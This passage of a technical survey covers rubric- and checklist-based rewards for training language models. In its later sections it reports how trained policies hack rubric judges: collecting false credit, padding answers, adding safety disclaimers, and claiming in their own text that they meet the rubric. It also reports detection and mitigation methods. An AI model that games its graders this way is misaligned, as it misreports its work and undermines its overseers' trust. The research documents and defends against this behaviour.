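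In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the candidate-based checklist in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%. GPT-4o's preferences on 500 instructions were similar. However, the researchers rated the candidate-based checklists as more comprehensive than the direct ones, while GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive.

Viswanathan and colleagues then produced candidate-based checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each answer on each criterion 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. When a program could check a criterion exactly, such as whether a required word appeared, the program's result made up half the score. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist that requires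 a direct response in a suitable tone, without off-topic material.

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on pairs of answers with DPO rather than GRPO. They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. The table's FollowBench column shows how often an answer met every constraint in the prompt, and the InFoBench column shows the share of requirements met. The last two columns show win rates on general requests.

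| Training | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Reward model (Skywork, 27B) | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Direct checklist | 72.8 | 84.3 | – | – |
| Candidate-based checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The judge without a checklist is the same 72B model with nearly the same prompt, so the checklist probably explains most of the difference between that row and the last one. The claim in the paper's title holds for prompts with explicit constraints, but on AlpacaEval the reward model did better than the checklists, even after a correction for length (41.5 to 37.1).

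### Criteria from preferred and rejected answers

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used contrast on a larger scale. A language model reads a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and writes two kinds of criteria: hard rules, which are explicit in the prompt, and principles, which describe less explicit qualities. In one example, the task is to make "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The hard rule is to put the sentence in the negative. One principle is to keep its meaning and intent otherwise, which the rejected answer does not do.

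The same model then judges the two answers with the new rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong choice. Rubrics that lead to the right choice for a poor reason still pass this filter. For some of the science and medical data, reward models chose the preferred answer, so the rubrics may also reflect those models' biases.

The collection covers about 35,700 instructions. Liu and colleagues used it to fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write rubrics from the prompt alone and the other to judge answers with them. Together they averaged 70.1 on tests of choosing the better answer. The best existing judge of similar size averaged 61.7, a difference of 8.4 points that the paper reports as "8.4%". Qwen3-8B without this training averaged 57.7 when prompted to do both jobs. Training changed both the rubric writer and the judge, so we can't tell from this comparison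 how much the rubrics improved.

### How far model-written criteria fall short

RubricBench measures rubric quality more directly. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, for instance because the worse one is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. People wrote 2 to 10 criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then changed only the rubric, using the same judge throughout.

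| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 27% is also in percentage points. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the human rubric raised accuracy by 27.1 points, or 47% in relative terms. The gain ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points across the seven judges tested. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer often looks better too.

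Model-written rubrics did not match human ones even when they had more criteria. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% using two human-written criteria per prompt, but 58.0% using a full rubric it wrote itself. On safety prompts, model-written rubrics led to accuracies of 25 to 39%, worse than guessing, while human rubrics gave 89 to 95%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the human rubrics stating when a model should refuse.

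Model-written rubrics contained 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and over half of their criteria matched no human criterion. But an unmatched criterion may still be sensible. *Rubricon* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the same answers with the human and model-written rubrics and correlating the resulting rankings.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), using JudgeBench and PPE. JudgeBench had 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and PPE had 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

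| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined by Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The fall from 55.6% to 42.9% applies only to rubrics written from the prompt alone. When GPT-4o also used sample answers to write its rubrics, they improved results on JudgeBench and slightly worsened them on PPE. In RubricBench, by contrast, judges did somewhat better with their own rubrics than with none. One possible reason is that the better answer in a JudgeBench pair often depends on correctness, while a rubric written from the prompt alone may reward structure and explanation instead.

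The refinement method starts with eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. The method drops any criterion that favours a weak model's answer over a strong model's, and any that repeats another. On average, the rubrics grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The weights then correct for overlap. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, the weights are

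$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, and all have variance 1, the overlapping ones each get a weight of 0.75 and the third gets 1.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement depended on which models wrote the sample answers. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Gemini's answers may have worked partly as references, giving GPT-4o solutions it wouldn't have found itself.

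### When a criterion stops affecting training

A criterion has no effect on the GRPO update when all the answers in a group score the same on it, as with the rarely named X-ray sign in the ankle rubric. The same would happen if the policy wrote four answers to the savings question and all four scored the same on a criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the rate is missing | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
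| Asks whether the 120,000 is a single deposit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a formula the user can apply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| **Advantage** | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The criterion with the smallest weight determines all four advantages. Deleting the other two criteria would change the rewards to 1, 0, 1 and 0 but leave the advantages unchanged. Once B and D also include the formula, every answer earns 0.67 and the policy learns nothing more from this prompt, even though no answer has included a question about what the 120,000 means.

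Researchers call a criterion saturated when every answer in the group meets it. Keeping it does no harm apart from the extra grading, and it matters again if some answers stop meeting it. A criterion that no answer meets may describe what the policy still needs to learn.

A single group in which all four answers meet a criterion is weak evidence that the criterion is saturated. A policy that meets the criterion only 90% of the time will still produce such a group about 66% of the time.

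### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, observe that rubrics written in advance mostly describe good qualities and can't anticipate every fault. One fault that has appeared in rubric training is self-praise, where the policy tells the reader that its advice is the most relevant and the judge believes it. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every step:

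1. The current policy writes eight answers to the prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
3. A further prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
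4. The judge grades the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. The first column reports results using human rubrics for other prompts, with no added criteria.

| Rubric in training | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
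|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Model-written, fixed | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human, plus comparison with initial model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human, plus comparison with previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparison with the previous step raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over fixed human rubrics, but by only 2.4 points after correcting for length, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. This correction also removes the advantage of human rubrics over model-written ones. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found little difference between the two in training. The large gap between them in judging accuracy on RubricBench has therefore not yet been matched by a similar gap between the policies trained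 with them.

The paper also proves that the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. This supports adding missing criteria, but the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there. A new criterion that rewards the wrong thing introduces another error.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. For most prompts, GPT-4.1 first wrote a set of permanent criteria from search results. At each step it then read the group's answers and proposed more criteria, some rewarding useful information that an answer had found and others penalizing faults such as copying sources word for word. After scoring, the method dropped any added criterion on which all the answers tied, and of the rest it kept those whose scores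 had the highest standard deviation.

This ranking keeps the rubric short but favours criteria that split the group evenly, whatever they are about. A criterion about bullet points that four of eight answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, so it ranks above one about a dangerous error that seven of the eight avoid, which has 0.33. The method would also drop a criterion against a fault once every answer had the fault, though the permanent criteria give some protection against this. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. The training also included rewards for format, searching and citations, so the evolving criteria may account for only part of the gain.

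### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, change only the saturated criteria. They tested the method on video scripts, where a rubric has three to eight criteria, each with its own maximum score. For each prompt:

1. The policy writes eight scripts, and the judge scores them on every criterion.
2. Criteria on which all eight scripts have the maximum score become eligible for replacement. Those on which all scripts do badly stay.
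3. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and replaces up to three eligible criteria with new ones that have the same maximum scores.
4. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria. GRPO uses these scores together with the old scores on the remaining criteria.
5. The revised rubric applies the next time the prompt comes up.

The main ablation varied what the new criteria describe. A script earns full marks on a "flaws" criterion by avoiding a fault seen in the group, and on a "qualities" criterion by showing a desired feature. GPT-5.4 scored scripts for 596 new prompts on twelve fixed metrics. The results are averages over four runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

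| Rubric | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.66 |
| Fixed, one per prompt | 71.98 |
| Fixed, shared by all prompts of a type | 72.81 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |
| RARE, new criteria for qualities | 73.96 |
| RARE, both | 74.63 |
| RARE, new criteria for flaws | 75.80 |

Using criteria about flaws raised scores by 3.82 points over fixed per-prompt rubrics and by 2.99 points over the shared rubric, the stronger baseline. These criteria restored differences between the scripts in 78.2% of revisions, compared with 67.5% for criteria about qualities. A script can avoid a flaw in many ways, so criteria about flaws may suit a task with many good answers. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and did the final scoring, which could favour RARE. However, human raters preferred RARE's scripts in 38 of 60 comparisons with scripts from the fixed per-prompt rubrics, and preferred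 the other scripts in 13.

When a group of answers gets nearly equal rewards, the answers may be nearly identical, or the rubric may be failing to distinguish them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with RACE, a method that trains one model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics. RACE measures how varied the tied answers are by comparing their three-word sequences and their embeddings. It leaves the group out of policy training in both cases, but only if the answers vary does it store the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a training example for rubric writing.

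When rewards stay high and nearly equal across many groups, training switches to writing rubrics. A new rubric earns more reward the further apart it scores a stored pair of answers, provided it favors the same answer as the old rubric. If the old rubric gave both answers exactly the same score, a fixed rule decides which counts as better, so the model may learn to prefer the worse one.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn. They used RewardBench 2 to test how well the rubrics help a small judge choose the best answer, and they tested the policy on eight benchmarks with checkable answers.

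| Version | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.2 | 73.0 |
| Policy also learns from nearly tied groups | 48.7 | 70.8 |
| Rubric writer trains on random examples | 47.9 | 71.4 |
| Switching at random times | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Switching at fixed times | 44.3 | 71.3 |
| Thresholds stay at their initial values | 47.1 | 72.1 |

Skipping the nearly tied groups helped the policy most, which fits the earlier point that GRPO turns tiny differences in reward into large advantages. The timing of the switch had the largest effect on the rubrics. None of the eight policy benchmarks tests open-ended writing, so the evidence for RACE on that kind of task is weaker than the evidence for RARE.

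*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also revises criteria that no answer meets. The policy writes some answers with the rubric in its prompt and some without. If the policy fails a criterion even when it can see the rubric, a model loosens that criterion, for example by accepting partial progress. If every answer meets a criterion, the model tightens it. The method also includes an extra form of training on the rubric-guided answers. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 66.4 over seven benchmarks, compared with 65.4 for OnlineRubrics and 64.0 for fixed rubrics.

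### Whether a changing rubric still measures progress

If the rubric changes, a reward of 0.8 late in training doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at the start. The reward can fall because the criteria became stricter or rise because they became looser. Rewards are also hard to compare between runs that use different fixed rubrics. Shen and colleagues report that the reward rose by up to 160% with their refined rubrics and by 10 to 20% with simpler ones, but each run was scored with its own rubric. Responses score low at first under a demanding rubric, which leaves room for a large percentage gain.

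This doesn't disturb the GRPO update, since all the answers in a group are scored on the same criteria. Rezaei and colleagues and Tian and colleagues measure progress with tests that stay fixed throughout training. Tian and colleagues also continued training from one checkpoint in two runs, one with the original shared rubric and one with a revised version. After 20 steps, the policy trained with the revised rubric scored 0.79 points higher on the fixed metrics, a small gain that can't be due to changes in the reward scale.

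A harder problem is that the rubric may drift from its purpose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that new criteria may separate answers by superficial features such as length or format. Loosening a criterion can also lower a standard that matters. For example, when a criterion penalises a fault, their method may end up penalising only clear violations.

One response is to keep the original criteria, as OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu do. RARE removes them, so Tian and colleagues checked whether the policy still met the removed criteria. New scripts earned full marks on them in 86.6% of cases halfway through training and in 90.4% at the end. So the policy hadn't learned these criteria as fully as eight perfect scores suggested, but it didn't forget them after they were removed.

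The choice of comparison also affects which kinds of drift a method can detect. If the policy's answers grow slightly longer at every step, consecutive versions look almost the same, but the latest version clearly differs from the initial model. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, comparison with the initial model gave the higher length-controlled win rate, 31.5 versus 30.4, although the gap is small enough to be chance.

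## How training exploits rubric judges and incomplete rubrics

Training can raise a rubric reward in two ways without improving the answers. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important, even if the judge is right about every criterion.

The essential criterion in the sprained-ankle rubric requires an answer to name a sign that calls for an X-ray. A judge that credits this criterion when the answer only tells the patient to see a doctor if worried has made a mistake, which a better judge would avoid. Another answer might name the sign, recommend ice, give a recovery time and avoid heat, but also tell the patient to go running the next day. Even a perfectly accurate judge would give this answer the full reward of 1.00 because no criterion mentions running, so penalising that advice requires a new criterion.

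### How often the judge gives false credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. GPT-4o-mini is cheap but makes many mistakes, while GPT-OSS-120B is more accurate but costs much more to run.

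A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers as the training judge, using the same criteria and instructions. Training did not use the panel's scores. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore comes from the judges, not the rubric.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

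$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the judge newly credits that criterion and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the credit for the one with weight 2, the rate is 2/6, or 33%.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | False credits, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
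|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% rising to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% rising to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28% |

A judge that gives false credit in 10% of its verdicts can still have an exploitation rate of 39%, because most answers fail most criteria. Suppose answers meet 25 of 100 criteria, and the judge correctly credits 18 of those and wrongly credits 10 others. Then 10 of its 28 credits, or 36%, are false.

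The rate can rise during training even if the judge doesn't make more mistakes. If 60 new credits are sound and 40 are false, the rate is 40%. If the policy later improves more slowly, and only 20 new credits are sound while 40 are still false, the rate is 67%.

Other measurements are stronger evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward rose until the end, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this fall as 25% of the earlier gain, but their scores give 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge also started near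 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### What the judges get wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each one, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for ice and a time limit, and the answer recommends ice without a limit |
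| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why heat is harmful, and the answer only says to avoid it |
| Credit for something related | 29.4% | The criterion asks about being unable to put weight on the foot, and the answer mentions swelling |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. In a third of cases, a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. The judges already had instructions to give credit only when every part was present, so splitting such criteria into separate ones may work better than repeating the instruction.

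A policy can also exploit a judge by claiming that its answers meet the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a policy on science answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for phrases about their own correctness, structure or length. One answer to a physics question included the claim that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to ignore such claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

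The policy's training before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Another policy had first learned to match the larger model's next-token probabilities on text it had written itself. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The fine-tuned policy may have learned the habit from the answers it imitated, because the model that wrote them could see the rubric and was trying to satisfy it.

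The panel in the exploitation experiments isn't ground truth either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per domain, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and a unanimous panel scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same as the unanimous panel, with 80.2 and 80.1, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

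So when GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. The panel's mistakes may account for some of the strong judge's 15–28% exploitation rate, although the paper calls its rates lower bounds. The evidence against the weak judge is firmer. The expert comparison used answers from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show how accurate any of these judges are on text from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge. Each training run also used only one random seed.

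### Correct verdicts on worse answers

To look for omissions in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

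The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table includes the same comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Medical prompts: untrained | Trained | HealthBench: untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
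| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The average answer to the medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which fits the rubrics' weighting. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or the absence of something made up 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

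Factual correctness ratings may have fallen because answers made more claims, not because a larger proportion of those claims was false. The rating depends on the number of errors, with one or two giving a 5 and five or more giving a 1. An answer with three times as many claims can therefore get a lower rating even if the same proportion is wrong. Across checkpoints, answers that met more presence criteria contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.008). The additional false claims still matter, because a patient is worse off reading five false statements than two.

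Even the graders without the rubric had instructions that named the qualities in the table and told them to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible, but it works against what the rubrics reward, so the 78.4% partly reflects the wording of the instructions. A comparison by doctors or patients would be more convincing. People did dislike the 710-word answers in Li and colleagues' experiment, even though GPT-4 rated them highly.

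On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects on these prompts to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and prohibitions. The rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the policy never trained on them and these graders didn't see them. Length is a more likely reason, since answers to these prompts grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

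A rubric can also require a false answer. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote questions for *ImpossibleRubrics* that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. A model-written rubric gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if missing evidence meant no effect. An answer with that figure scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that no probability could be derived scored 36.

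Across 150 such questions, rubrics from eleven models let a dishonest answer score at least as high as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases. The rates depend heavily on the model used to identify dishonest answers. On 45 harder questions, changing only that model's configuration raised the rate from 33% to 76%, with the same rubrics and answers. The attacking model could also read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't.

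### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, which measures how much the policy's behaviour would change if it were given the rubric.

For each of 300 prompts, the policy writes ten answers with the rubric in its instructions. A program then computes the average log-probability per token that the same policy gives these answers with the rubric ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$) and without it ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is the average difference:

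$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}$$

Suppose an answer that names the X-ray sign has an average log-probability of −0.8 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, a gap of −0.5. If the policy learns to mention such signs unprompted, the second figure might rise to −0.9, shrinking the gap to −0.1. Learning a phrase that merely fools the judge wouldn't make these answers more likely. Answers written with the rubric in view are also a good target. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83, and never scored the policy's ordinary answers above about 0.38.

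Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's own score did not indicate when to stop. Stopping by the gap had only a small practical benefit, though. For the three sizes of medical policy, it lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45–1.81% when stopping at the training judge's highest score.

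The gap can't show that a rubric omits something. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of the medical run, but graders without the rubric still preferred the untrained model.

### Which biases a policy discovers

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades the answer against the rubric and a second checks for a chosen feature. The training reward is

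$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers can compare this reward with the rubric score alone and see when the two separate.

The four features were particular words, a tone marked by phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a particular format. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on either VerInstruct (a collection of instruction-following tasks) or HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the two rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also used the first 60 steps to compute an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did. The last column compares each policy's performance on HealthBench or IFBench, an instruction-following test,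 with that of a policy trained without a planted bias.

| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | Points lost on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 9.6 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | None | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 | 4.2 |
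| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 3.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 11.3 |
| HealthBench | Format | – | None | – |

The policy found a bias sooner when the feature was about as common in good answers as in poor ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on the rubric score then reinforces the feature along with the good answers. When the feature appears mostly in poor answers, training discourages it. This evidence comes from only six runs, and how often a feature occurs at the start probably matters too. The researchers think two of the biases went unexploited because their features were rare.

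Once the policy had found a bias, its use of the feature usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format bias on VerInstruct spread more slowly. The untrained model could produce this format on request only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. Self-praise appeared late but harmed performance the most, leaving the policy worse than the untrained model on both benchmarks.

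The planted bonus is large and works every time, so these experiments don't show how often hacking happens with ordinary judges. They do suggest watching for features that often accompany good answers, probably including length and tidy headings.

The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without access to the separate rubric score. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that checked each step on its own missed three of the six cases.

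### Dropping criteria at random

Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy for false credit, but it is expensive because the judge has to grade every answer at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and changes the rubric instead. At each step, a program removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria before computing the reward. The judge grades all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The program draws a new selection the next time the prompt comes up.

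Dropout mainly weakens the reinforcement of tricks that depend on a single criterion. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the program drops five at random. If an answer beats the others only because a template satisfies "well organised", it loses that advantage half the time. An answer that is better on eight criteria will be better on at least three of the five that remain, so it still scores higher.

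The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and tested them on other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, graded the answers. The table shows the average scores it gave over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
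| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who can check saved versions with a strong judge and keep the best one would gain much less from dropout. In the medical run, dropping 60% of the criteria left the score slightly below that of the run without dropout.

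Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all require clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50% and gave further gains in both domains at every model size.

Dropout makes judge errors and badly chosen criteria harder to exploit when the exploit depends on one or a few criteria. It can't penalise behaviour that the full rubric never mentions, and it does little against a judge that is too generous on every criterion.

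### Repeating verdicts

When a judge gives different verdicts on the same answer, GRPO may reinforce a difference that is only noise. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects such inconsistency by asking the judge for each verdict five times. The table shows how often the judge might credit four answers on two criteria.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
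| Recommends ice | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Has a reassuring tone | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With one verdict per answer, the tone criterion could easily appear to separate the answers as clearly as the ice criterion does. Repetition reveals that the judge is close to guessing. For each criterion, the method compares the variance between answers, $\sigma_B^2$, with the variance among repeated verdicts on the same answer, $\sigma_W^2$. With $K$ verdicts per answer, the reliability is

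$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/K}$$

A statistical model estimates the probability that $\rho$ is at least one half. If this probability is too low, the criterion doesn't count for that group of answers. Developers can exempt criteria that must always apply, such as safety rules.

The tests used health, law, finance and other professional questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Over 40% of the criterion signals on HealthBench were unstable. The filter raised the average score from 30.62 to 33.71 for a 4B policy and from 43.85 to 47.51 for a 30B policy. The baseline also averaged five verdicts, so the gain comes from discarding criteria. Averaged over three runs, the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. But the same judge appears to have graded the test answers, so the scores could miss a policy that exploits the judge's consistent mistakes.

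Making the judge deterministic is a poor substitute because it lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%, even though the verdicts were more stable. The filter has a similar weakness, because it keeps any criterion on which the judge is consistently wrong. For example, if the judge always accepts "see a doctor if you are worried" as an X-ray sign, it gives false credit all five times it is asked, and the filter keeps the criterion.

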